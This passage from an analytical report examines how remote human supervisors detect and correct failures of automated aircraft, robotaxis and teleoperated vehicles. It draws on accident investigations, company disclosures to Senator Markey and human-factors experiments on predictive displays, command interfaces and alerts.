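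Automatic landing reduces the effect of distance more than local crews do, because fast corrections no longer have to cross any link. The switch to automatic landing probably helped, but a fall in accidents would not show how much if training and aircraft were also improving. Pilots still land manually when the automatic system cannot, as happened in a more recent accident in Japan.

### When the link fails and returns

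On 22 August 2023, an MQ-9A was approaching Kanoya Air Base. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the pilot had planned an automatic landing, but the aircraft was too high, so he landed it manually. It touched down normally. The link from the ground station then failed, and the lost-link program began another take-off to get the aircraft safely away from the ground.

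| Time after touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Pilot moves the throttle lever to idle |
| 3 s | Link fails and the aircraft applies full power |
| 12 s | Aircraft leaves the runway |
| 18 s | Link returns and the engine follows the lever back to idle |
| 22 s | Aircraft stalls |
| 29 s | Pilot applies full throttle and raises the nose steeply |
| 33 s | Aircraft hits the runway |

While the link was down, the crew had 15 seconds to keep the engine from returning to idle, either by moving the throttle lever forward or by turning off the ground data terminal. The procedures also required the sensor operator, the second crew member, to check the throttle. The board attributed the accident to the loss of the link and the crew's failure to carry out and check these steps. It also found that the pilot made the stall worse by raising the nose too far.

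Turning off the terminal would have helped at Kanoya, but at Nogales it removed the pilot's chance to restart the engine. A crew therefore can't rely on it every time something goes wrong. They have to know what the aircraft is doing and whether it can continue safely without them.

This crew did get warnings. The station gave a loud beep and a red message, and the camera switched from daylight to infrared. The recordings show that the crew realised the aircraft was taking off again, but not that the lost-link program was responsible. A pilot on board would have heard and felt the engine go to full power, and there would have been no radio link between the lever and the engine. The pilot had more than 1,500 hours on the MQ-9A, so inexperience with the aircraft is an unlikely explanation.

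The investigators found degraded ground equipment and a damaged antenna cable on the aircraft. The cable damage had forced the crew to use a less suitable antenna setting. The crew had experienced link problems daily during their deployment, which the board thought should have prepared them. These problems might also have made another link warning seem routine, although the published findings include no test of that explanation.

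*A Weak Link*, from Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a similar accident during take-off. The link failed while the pilot was steering right, and the aircraft began to take off by itself. The sensor operator was slow to carry out the procedure that would have blocked new commands. When the link briefly returned, the right-rudder command steered the aircraft towards the edge of the runway. In both accidents, the returning link transmitted a command that no longer suited what the aircraft was doing.

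At Nogales, the NTSB found other weaknesses in the lost-link plans. Nobody had used a standard safety method to choose the routes or given enough thought to keeping them away from populated areas. The aircraft could not land by itself, so if contact did not return, it would run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route. Pilots also did not fully understand the program. One had entered a lost-link altitude at take-off but did not raise it when the aircraft reached an area that required a higher one.

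The Nogales aircraft was gliding down through airspace not reserved for it, while air traffic controllers expected it to follow its usual lost-link course at 15,000 feet. To save power, it had shut down its transponder, the device that reports its identity and altitude to controllers. Neither the pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency.

These lost-link programs handled a broken link only if other conditions held. The Nogales program needed a working engine, the route in the handover accident needed enough fuel, and the Kanoya program needed the pilot's lever to match the engine when contact returned. A supervisor who assumes that a disconnected aircraft will fly safely on its own may miss a second problem that prevents it from doing so.

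### Failures that crews catch

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, affects how investigators judge what a crew should have noticed. The NTSB's factual report states that the Nogales pilot "should have seen" warnings of low engine torque and abnormal exhaust temperature. A later NTSB letter explains why these warnings might have been hard to find among the others. Someone who already knows that the engine stopped can pick out the relevant warnings much more easily than a pilot who thinks the console may have frozen.

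The Kanoya findings raise a similar problem. The board classified the crew's error as overlooking a warning, a category it defines as covering only warnings that people have correctly perceived and understood. Yet it also found that the crew did not know the lost-link program had started. The crew may have heard the beep without understanding it, or understood it and attended to something more urgent. These errors call for different remedies, and the crash does not show which occurred.

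Accident files also leave out most of the failures that crews handle well. Another U.S. Air Force investigation covered an MQ-9A accident in August 2025. The crew recognised that the engine had failed, tried to restart it, declared an emergency and made a forced landing in a relatively isolated area. The case entered the accident record only because they still lost the aircraft.

Two fleets' accident files might look much the same even if their crews catch failures at very different rates. If one fleet's crews catch 990 of 1,000 failures (99 percent) and another's catch 10 of 20 (50 percent), each fleet could have ten accidents in which the crew missed a failure.

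After the Nogales accident, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require every operator of unmanned aircraft to report all incidents and malfunctions affecting safety within 30 days, whether or not an aircraft crashed. Such reports could show how often crews recover from failures like the one in 2004. They would still omit any failure that nobody noticed and that did no harm.

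## Records and investigations of driverless taxis

Regulators' records of driverless taxis, like aircraft accident files, leave out routine operation. Regulators hear about crashes and some traffic violations, but the companies hold the records of ordinary days, when a remote worker answers a question and the car drives on. Most public information about this routine work comes from letters that seven American companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026.

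### How a vehicle gets help

At all seven companies, the automated driving system normally drives, and remote staff help on request. Aurora's remote staff can send its driverless trucks information or advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate them, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). If nobody answers a request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

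Waymo's letter describes the process in the most detail. When a car meets an ambiguous scene, its software sends a question to an available agent with the right certification. Questions range from whether the car is clean to what path it should take around an obstacle. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Meanwhile, the software keeps driving and usually resolves the question before the agent replies. The software can use or reject any answer it receives. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

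Nobody watches the cars between requests, so agents never learn of a failure that the software does not detect. If the software classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, better training or a faster link for the agents would make no difference. By August 2026 Waymo was expanding to 15 American cities, and its cars kept encountering situations that they "have no script to handle", according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Agents can help only with the situations that the software flags as unusual.

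Remote staff also learn of some failures from alerts sent by the car, though often too late to prevent harm. Waymo's cars send an alert after a collision, and it should arrive in about 100 milliseconds. When one of them struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. In the NTSB's account, the agent became involved after the impact, which is consistent with Waymo's design, as it leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car.

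Tesla's staff also wait for requests, which can come from a passenger as well as from the car. Besides advising, they can, as a last resort, take over a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 miles per hour and drive it at up to 10. Tesla says in its letter that this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used this only in training.

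### Delays and missing figures

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compiled the companies' delay figures from their letters and from later correspondence:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | None published |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | None published |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None published |
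| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | None published |
| Zoox | None published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None given | None given |
| Tesla | None given | None given |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established an equivalent limit for remote assistance. Delay matters most when a person is steering remotely. Tesla, whose staff sometimes do this, gave no figure for its delay.

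The link between a Waymo taxi and its remote agent adds about 0.3 seconds to each exchange when the agent is in the United States and 0.5 seconds when the agent is abroad. Each exchange takes several seconds, so moving the overseas work to the United States would save little time.

Waymo and Markey's office also disagree about whether physical distance affects the delay. Waymo argues that network layout matters much more, because its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's office replies that the overseas delay is two-thirds higher. Both observations are consistent with the speed of light in optical fibre, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed, 1,000 miles adds only about 8 milliseconds. The roughly 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco to the Philippines, where Waymo has its overseas centres, add at least 55 milliseconds, more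 than half of the difference.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often people help their vehicles. Waymo told Markey that requests for help per mile had fallen, but treated the number as a trade secret. It also argued that the raw number is a poor measure of the driving system, because the software resolves most of its requests without human help.

Motional disclosed only how its mix of requests had changed. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026. This may be a large improvement, but if total interactions had grown fifteenfold, staff would be helping with as many obstacles as before.

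### The Austin school bus

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Novi, Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past the bus without a crash while the stop arms were still extended.

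Network delay is an unlikely explanation, because a moment earlier the bus was in the same place with the same signals on. A delay of 150 milliseconds, Waymo's median, or even 500 milliseconds, May Mobility's stated worst case, would not have changed what the agent saw. A frozen picture, or one taken many seconds earlier, might not have shown the signals, but the NTSB has not published what was on the agent's screen.

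The agent may instead have had a blurred picture, misread the question or pressed the wrong button. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, which could also have misled the agent. Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether the link was slow. The agent's location makes both explanations less likely, since Waymo's staff without American licences work overseas. The agent also didn't need to know Texas traffic law, because they were asked about what they could see.

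In this case the software stopped for the bus and the supervisor sent the car on. The car's ability to reject advice didn't help, and it may not help in similar cases. A car can check a suggested route against its own sensors and hold back if a cyclist is in the way. But when it requests help determining whether a bus has active signals, its sensors haven't settled the matter, so it has little basis for overruling the answer.

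Suppose the software thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the signals are active, and agents answer this kind of question correctly 98 percent of the time. If the agent's errors are independent of the software's, the chance that the signals are active after a "No" is:

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 7.5 percent

The agent would probably be right, but a car that drove on in these circumstances would pass an active school bus about one time in 13. That is far too often when children may be crossing, so the software would need a stricter rule than following the more likely answer.

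The NTSB has not published a final report. It is also investigating a similar incident on 14 January and, according to Audacy, another on 25 March. The NTSB opened the investigation in January and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, or 12 to 24 months, according to Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses*.

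The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, is conducting a separate inquiry. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because a software fault could make them pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. Waymo said it had installed the fix on every affected car by mid-November, about two months before the incident with the Michigan agent. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was installed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

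The fix may have had an effect even though most of the incidents came after it. The school year had been running for only about three months before the fix, and NHTSA's count may cover a longer period afterwards. We also can't judge the agents' performance from the count, because a car that stops and then drives on may be following its own software or a wrong answer from an agent, and the two look identical from the bus.

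### The light that turned red

Delay more plausibly explains the mistake that Cummings described to Axios, in which a traffic light looked yellow to a Waymo operator but was already red. Even here, the operator's thinking time could easily matter more than the delay in the link.

Suppose a traffic light stays yellow for 4 seconds, the operator's video is 150 milliseconds late, and the operator looks at a random moment while the screen shows yellow. The real light has already turned red in just under 4 percent of cases. If the operator then takes 3 seconds to answer, and the answer takes another 150 milliseconds to reach the car, the light is red when it arrives in more than 80 percent of cases. Most of these outdated answers were correct when the operator looked.

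May Mobility told Markey that its system prevents vehicles from carrying out expired commands. A time limit like this could stop a vehicle from acting on an outdated answer about a traffic light, but it would not have helped in Austin, where the answer was wrong from the start.

Cummings's account is second-hand, and no published investigation appears to cover the incident. Nobody can tell how much the link contributed without knowing when the light changed, when the operator looked and when the answer arrived. The car also had its own view of the light, so a full explanation would have to include whether its software rejected the instruction and, if not, why.

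### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request for confirmation. According to the Cyprus Mail, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars sent requests at once that the answers were late. Cars sat at junctions with their hazard lights on, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

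Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports nearly 1,600 stalled Waymos. Waymo had just over 2,500 cars across five metropolitan areas at the time, so the 1,600 may be a count of stoppages that includes some cars more than once.

Here the software did detect its own uncertainty, but too few people were available to respond. Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 70 agents, the number Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later, each take 30 seconds per request. They can handle 140 requests a minute. If the fleet normally sends 70 a minute, the agents are busy half the time. If a blackout triples the requests to 210 a minute, the queue grows by 70 a minute. After ten minutes, 700 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait five minutes. Real cars sometimes cancel a request after resolving the problem themselves, which would shorten the queue.

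The earlier calculation of how many vehicles one person can supervise assumed that vehicles need help at different times. This assumption fails in a blackout because every car in the area faces the same problem at once. A company that staffs for an average day can therefore have too few people when demand for help is highest.

Waymo said that its confirmation rules dated from its early deployment and that it was updating the cars with information about power outages so that they could proceed "more decisively". This should reduce the number of confirmation requests, but it also means that a person is less likely to get a chance to correct the software if it misjudges a dark junction. The change could still be an improvement if agents make mistakes as often as the software does, but Waymo has not published either error rate.

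California's two robotaxi regulators said they were looking into the blackout, but neither appears to have published findings. Walford also mentions gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 that required Waymo cars to be towed, but does not indicate whether a shortage of remote staff contributed to it.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's filings to NHTSA describe crashes in which a remote person was driving. Electrek (2026) reports that in July 2025 a safety monitor asked for help because the car they were riding in would not move forward. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. A third crash happened in Houston after a car had stopped on a dead-end street. The remote driver steered it onto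 a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 miles per hour.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, later counted five such crashes in NHTSA data running to September 2026. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took over. Tesla left the remote operator out of the relevant field in two of the reports, so a search of only that field would miss them.

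Delay might have contributed to some of these crashes even though the obstacles were stationary, because the cars were moving. At 9 miles per hour, a car travels 2 metres in half a second, enough to reach a barricade that still looks a safe distance away on the screen. At 2 miles per hour it travels about 45 centimetres, so delay is a weaker explanation for the tree stump crash. A narrow camera view or a misjudgement could explain any of the crashes, and because Tesla refused to give a delay figure, it is hard to tell whether delay contributed.

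The 10-mile-per-hour limit probably made the crashes less severe, because a car at 9 miles per hour has less than a tenth of the kinetic energy it would have at 30. But neither the limit nor Tesla's other safeguards, which include checks on the connection and the car's condition, prevented the collisions.

These crashes are evidence about intervention, because in at least four of the five, someone or something had already recognised that the car was in difficulty, and the remote driver then failed when intervening. They fit the experiments in which people steered badly over a delayed link, but they don't show whether Tesla's staff would notice a car that was driving badly without sending a request for help.

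Remote drivers were in control in five of the 43 crashes that Motorhead counted for Tesla's robotaxis, or about 12 percent. If they drove 1 percent of the total distance, their crash rate per mile would be about 13 times that of the automated system. Tesla hasn't published how far they drove, and they take over only in awkward places where any driver would be more likely to hit something.

Motorhead also searched more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox and found none in which a remote person was driving, which is expected because the companies' staff can't drive the cars remotely. Remote advice could still contribute to crashes. The Austin incident would not appear in the search because the car hit nothing.

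### "Advice, not control"

Waymo argues that its agents advise the car rather than control it, and rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight throughout. The company contends that delay matters much less than it would for remote driving because the car remains responsible for driving, can refuse unsafe advice, and can find somewhere to pull over if the connection fails. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi "would not act upon" guidance based on outdated information if the guidance conflicted with reality or created a risk.

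Markey's office replies that the Austin car did act on bad advice. One case is enough to refute an unconditional promise like Zoox's, at least as a description of the industry. It can't show how often cars accept bad advice, because the public wouldn't hear about the times a car rejected it.

His office also argues that the companies' plans for a lost connection show how much they depend on remote staff, because a car that has to pull over when it can't reach anyone can't keep operating without them. The companies would answer that the car doesn't need remote staff to stay safe. The blackout suggests that this distinction is weaker than it sounds, since a car that stops safely for its passengers can still block a junction for everyone else.

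After the blackout, the Cyprus Mail quoted Cummings as arguing that remote operations exist so that people can step in when the system doesn't respond properly. Waymo's staff, however, mainly deal with cases the system itself refers to them. Cummings wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup staff for a catastrophic failure. Koopman added that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

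Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to employ agents abroad, and about half of its agents work in the Philippines. The agents there need a Philippine driving licence, pass drug tests and receive training in local road rules, while a senior team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. Markey's office considers this inadequate because an American licence requires an exam on American rules. It also worries that foreign laws may protect data less well.

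Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that Tesla told a California regulator its American staff know local roads better and have better connections. However, the one wrong answer that the NTSB has described came from Michigan, and Tesla's own American staff were driving in the crashes described above. These cases are too few to show that location makes no difference, but they show that employing people in the United States isn't enough to prevent errors.

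Waymo also cites a 2025 audit of its remote assistance by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which visited one of its centres for several days and confirmed that the company followed the industry's recommended practice. Waymo reports that in 127 million driverless miles its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas.

Critics dispute the safety comparison. Walford reports a Hunter College analysis that put Waymo's rate of serious or fatal crashes at 1.5 times that of New York City's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. That analysis compares Waymo's national record with professional drivers in a single city. Waymo's comparison with drivers in the same areas seems fairer, though the company produced that figure itself. Neither comparison separates the remote agents' contribution from the software's. A fleet could have an excellent record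 because its software rarely fails, even if its agents noticed almost none of the failures.

Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, had caused no collisions in the incidents under investigation, and performed better than human drivers. Five human drivers passed the Austin bus along with the Waymo, and drivers there had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. But Waymo's cars make up a small share of the traffic, so a fair comparison would require each group's number of violations per encounter.

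Markey concluded that the companies had shown "a stunning lack of transparency" and urged federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo replied that detailed figures on requests and incidents would help its competitors, and pointed out that it doesn't ask NHTSA to hide the descriptions in its crash reports. The commercial concern may be genuine, but a company could still give the figures to a regulator in confidence.

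### What it would take to measure detection

The share of failures that remote staff catch is simple to define:

catch rate = failures that staff correct / all failures

Markey asked how often vehicles request help and how often a person's answer changes the vehicle's plan, and every company withheld both figures. Even with them, one would need to know how often the original plan was wrong, how often the person's answer was wrong, and how often the vehicle rejected a wrong answer. The count of failures would also have to include those for which the vehicle never asked for help.

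Leaving out those silent failures could make remote staff look much better than they are. Suppose that, without help, a fleet's software would wrongly pass 20 stopped school buses. It refers 15 of these cases to remote agents, who answer 14 correctly. The agents catch 93 percent of the failures referred to them but only 70 percent of all the failures, because the other five never reach them.

Agents can also introduce errors, as the one in Austin apparently did. Suppose the software requests help with another 200 buses, for which it would have waited correctly on its own, and agents wrongly clear it to pass two of them. The fleet then commits eight violations instead of 20, so the agents have helped a great deal, but they caused a quarter of the violations that remain. A regulator who saw only the eight violations could not tell how many the agents had prevented or caused.

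School buses offer an unusually good way to count failures, because many carry cameras that record passing vehicles whether or not the vehicle's software detected a problem. Waymo logs every exchange between its cars and its remote agents. Matching the two sets of records would show which violations followed a wrong answer from an agent and which happened without the car asking for help. Most other failures are not recorded this way. To find out how often a car passes too close to a cyclist without asking for help, an independent reviewer would have to check a random sample of ordinary driving.

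## Tests of remedies

Engineers can try to compensate for a supervisor's distance from the machine. Force feedback, sound and headsets restore some of the sensations the supervisor loses. Other remedies predict what delayed video doesn't yet show, leave fast corrections to the machine, alert the supervisor to trouble, or stop the machine when nobody can help. Most tests measured how well people controlled the machine or how much they liked the display. Some remedies could make a fault harder to notice.

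### Predicting the present from an old picture

A predictive display draws the machine where it probably is now, on top of a picture that shows where it was. Suppose a remote driver's video is 300 milliseconds old and a command takes another 100 milliseconds to reach the car. Anything the driver does now takes effect 400 milliseconds after the moment in the picture. If the car has speed *v* and rate of turn *ω*, then during a total delay *T* it moves approximately:

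forward = *vT*

sideways = ½*vωT*²

change of heading = *ωT*

At 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and a turn of 0.2 radians per second, the car will have moved 4 metres forward and 16 centimetres to the side, and turned about 4.6 degrees. The display draws an outline of the car there, and the driver steers the outline. The outline responds to the steering wheel at once, so if the prediction is right, the delay no longer destabilises the driver's corrections.

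*Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) reports a simulation with a 500-millisecond round-trip delay, in which a car driven with a predictive display followed the same path as one driven without delay. Without the display, the car followed a worse path but still avoided every obstacle, because an automatic controller corrected the late commands.

Tests with people have found more modest gains. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) cites an experiment by Dybvik in which a simple predictive display brought a 20 percent improvement among 57 participants. In *Far Out* (2024), a doctoral dissertation from Munich, Graf tested the Predictive Corridor display on 32 people driving a simulator at up to 15 km/h with a constant 400-millisecond round-trip delay. The display shows the car's predicted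 position and, beyond that, the strip of road the car would cover while braking to a stop if the link failed.

In a lane-change course, participants hit an average of 0.74 fewer cones per run with the corridor, according to Graf's text, although the averages in his table differ by only 0.51. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes that the display can't make driving worse. Participants also rated their workload 22.5 percent lower with the corridor. In an emergency stop, however, they stopped about half a metre further short of the line. The corridor may have exaggerated the stopping distance, because Graf gives the braking part as *v*²/*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the deceleration, which is twice the usual formula.

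*SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2023) points out that predictions get worse on slippery roads and in crosswinds, because the model of the car doesn't include them. Suppose the driver turns the wheel enough for a turn of 0.5 radians per second, but the tyres slide and the car goes straight on. With the same speed and delay as before, the outline shows the car turning normally, 40 centimetres to the side of the real car. The error lasts as long as the car slides, but it doesn't keep growing, because each new picture gives the display a fresh starting point.

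A predictor can instead extrapolate from the car's recent movements, without a model of its tyres or steering. This kind of predictor lags when the car's behaviour changes, and combining it with a model has brought little improvement. Graf's predictor added the driver's current steering input to the car's reported speed and rate of turn. In a simulated lane change, this reduced the error in predicted position by 7.3 percent. Adding the steering input probably also makes the display worse at revealing a steering fault, because the predicted outline follows the driver's command even if the wheels don't.

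The same error could help a supervisor if the display kept a record of it. When a new picture arrives, the software can compare the car's real position with the predicted one. If the car keeps appearing 40 centimetres to the right of its predicted position, there is a problem with its tyres, its steering or the software's model. A display that redraws the outline from each new picture discards this information. An experiment could test whether showing the error helps people notice a fault sooner.

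The rest of the scene is also out of date. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 45 centimetres during a 300-millisecond video delay, so an up-to-date outline of the car can appear to miss someone the car is about to hit. Some displays therefore also predict the movements of other road users, which is harder because the software has no data on their intentions.

Newer systems generate a whole predicted picture. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) describes earlier neural networks that synthesise future video frames, but notes that researchers typically developed them for structured environments and did not evaluate their accuracy under delay in settings as changeable as driving. A wrong prediction could show a realistic empty road where a child has just stepped out, whereas a wrong outline at least leaves the original picture visible.

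### Scaling down the surgeon's movements

Motion scaling makes a surgical instrument move less than the surgeon's hand. Surgical robots commonly offer it for fine work, but it could also reduce the harm from delay. If the hand moves at 60 millimetres per second and the picture is 300 milliseconds late, an unscaled instrument travels 18 millimetres before the surgeon sees it move. At a scale of three to one, the instrument travels 6 millimetres.

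According to the crossover model, scaling down the instrument's movement should also make it easier to keep steady. With an effective delay of 0.6 seconds and a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, the phase margin is π/2 − 1.8, or −0.23 radians, so the surgeon's corrections make the instrument swing further and further. Halving the instrument's movement halves the crossover frequency if the surgeon's hands behave as before. The margin then becomes 0.67 radians and the swings die away.

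But the model also suggests that scaling may not help, since McRuer and Krendel found that people adapt to whatever they are controlling. A surgeon who finds the instrument sluggish may move faster and cancel the benefit. Even if scaling works, long movements take more hand travel and more pauses to reposition the handles. Scaling also doesn't shorten the delay before the surgeon sees an organ move with the patient's breathing.

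Scaling down the surgeon's hand movements could make a broken instrument harder to notice. If the surgeon moves a hand 12 millimetres and the instrument doesn't respond, it is 12 millimetres from where it should be at full scale, but only 4 millimetres at three-to-one scaling. These figures are calculated, not measured in patients. A trial would have to measure the surgeon's errors and task time at each scale, and separately how soon the surgeon noticed a fault.

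### Commands instead of steering

With predictive displays and scaling, the operator still sends every correction over the link. In remote assistance, the operator instead sends commands that the vehicle's software carries out. If a car has stopped behind a fallen branch, an instruction to pass the branch on the left is just as useful half a second later.

In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) asked eight experts to rate six ways of operating a car remotely. The experts considered five situations where an automated car had got stuck, such as a road blocked by a double-parked vehicle. The table shows the resulting ranks, with 1 as the best.

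| What the operator provides | Task time | Risk from operator's mistakes | Tolerance of network problems | Controllability | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Steering and speed, with automatic collision avoidance | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| A complete trajectory | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Points along a path | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A choice between suggested paths | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
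| Corrections to what the car has detected | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The two methods that the experts thought most tolerant of network problems ranked last for controllability. The experts explained that an operator usually can't change a decision after sending it. Brecht and colleagues define controllability as how well the operator can judge how critical a situation is, then choose and carry out a response. Of the five measures, it is the closest to supervision.

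These are opinions, as nobody drove a car in the workshop, and they depended on the situation. For a left turn through a gap in oncoming traffic, the experts preferred steering, and half of them thought that correcting what the car had detected couldn't solve the problem. Steering with automatic collision avoidance came first overall because it suited the widest range of situations. But the automation can override the operator, so if it has mistaken rain for an obstacle, it may block a correct command. Correcting the car's detections would prevent this, but the operator might delete a real obstacle.

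Few studies have compared remedies. In one simulation that Brecht and colleagues describe, sending the car complete trajectories worked better than direct steering under delay and on slippery roads, but took longer. In another study, correcting the car's detections was less mentally demanding than steering.

*Guiding, not Driving* tested a tablet interface with buttons for commands such as bypassing an obstacle or moving forward slowly. Fourteen people with experience of operating or developing remote vehicles clicked through 175 prepared screens covering a police roadblock, a busy junction and a fixed obstacle. All but one thought commands were a realistic and desirable way to guide a vehicle. On a scale from 1 (best) to 7, they gave the interface an average usability score of 2.78, close to the 2.82 benchmark from other products. Four preferred a steering wheel for the busy junction, where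 a motorcycle might appear after they had given the command.

The prototype could not show whether guidance by command is safer or faster. Participants could not judge how fast other vehicles were moving, and the screens included almost no errors, so nobody had to notice a command going wrong. The design also assumed that a stuck car would usually detect why it was stuck.

After sending a command, the operator still has to watch the car carry it out. The workshop experts assumed that with some methods the operator could disconnect immediately, which would save the most time but leave nobody watching. Even an operator who stays connected can miss a fault, because the car's controller again masks it by making small corrections. If the steering pulls to the right, a remote driver has to keep turning left and may wonder why, while an operator who has only sent a command sees the car follow its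 path until the controller reaches its limit.

An interface that shows the software's version of the scene can also make the software's mistakes harder to notice. The prototype showed the car from behind and above, a view that a real system would have to build from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors. One participant who had built something similar at work said that "the users stopped using the cameras". If the software fails to detect a pedestrian, a reconstruction based on its detections may also leave the pedestrian out. Operators who rely on the reconstruction would lose the independent view they need to catch the mistake.

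### Alerts that a vehicle may need help

A supervisor watching several vehicles needs to know which one to look at. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, had 24 people monitor simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine cars for 15 minutes each. Each car had its own video on a shared screen, a timer showing how long it had been stationary, and a text message giving its reason for stopping. Participants could assign a stuck car to an imaginary remote driver.

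A coloured border around each video showed the car's self-assessed status. Green meant that the car was not stopped. Amber appeared after ten seconds at a standstill and meant that the stop was probably temporary. Red meant that the car's system could not determine whether the car would be able to move again.

To test the amber alert, Bogg and Birrell removed it from the final stop of one car in each trial. Participants intervened significantly more often without the alert, both when the car needed help and when it didn't. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more cars that needed help.

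The amber border seems to have changed how readily people intervened, but there is no clear sign that it helped them tell the two kinds of stop apart. This fits its stated meaning, that there was a reason to wait. If the border stayed green when the alert was missing, it also contradicted the fact that the car had stopped, since green meant that the car was moving. Some participants may have taken this for a fault. People who had never seen an amber border might have behaved differently.

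Participants were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still (r = 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which participants couldn't see. They suggested a camera inside the car or more messages about the passengers' progress. Either would give them evidence about the stop, whereas the amber border mainly showed the software's assessment of it.

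Participants relied heavily on the cars' requests for help. They helped 92 percent of the time when a car asked and left it alone 94 percent of the time when it didn't. This works well if the requests are accurate. The 94 percent includes harmless stops, so it doesn't show how many cars in real trouble participants would have missed, but it does suggest that a car's failure to ask can discourage people from helping.

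Bogg and Birrell propose that a car should confirm when it is working as expected and send no message when it is unsure, so that the absence of a message is the warning. This would also cover a computer that had crashed, but not software that was confidently wrong, which would keep sending confirmations. All the failures in this experiment involved a stationary car. A car that drove steadily into a closed lane would have had a green border and no running timer.

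### Cues to hazards and to the car's intentions

Other displays mark the part of the picture the supervisor should look at. Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner (2024), in *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience*, showed 37 people at a remote-driving station 15 short videos of real streets. Nine videos contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian looking at a phone or a child's scooter lying between parked cars. Some videos had a box around the hazard, and some added a warning sign.

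A box lowered the average difficulty rating from 2.74 to 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 7, and adding the warning sign made almost no further difference. People were also somewhat more likely to identify the hazard, mainly when the clue was indirect, such as the scooter, which suggests that a child might be nearby. But six participants found boxes around such objects misleading, because an empty pushchair isn't dangerous in itself.

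The result for identification is weaker than its p-value of 0.012 suggests. The reported effect size matches an analysis that treats the 333 answers as independent, but 37 people gave nine answers each, and one person's answers tend to be similar. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded reaction times but did not analyse them in the paper. The researchers also chose which hazards the boxes marked. In a real vehicle, software would have to find the hazards, and a supervisor who had learned to look for boxes might pay less attention to a pedestrian without one.

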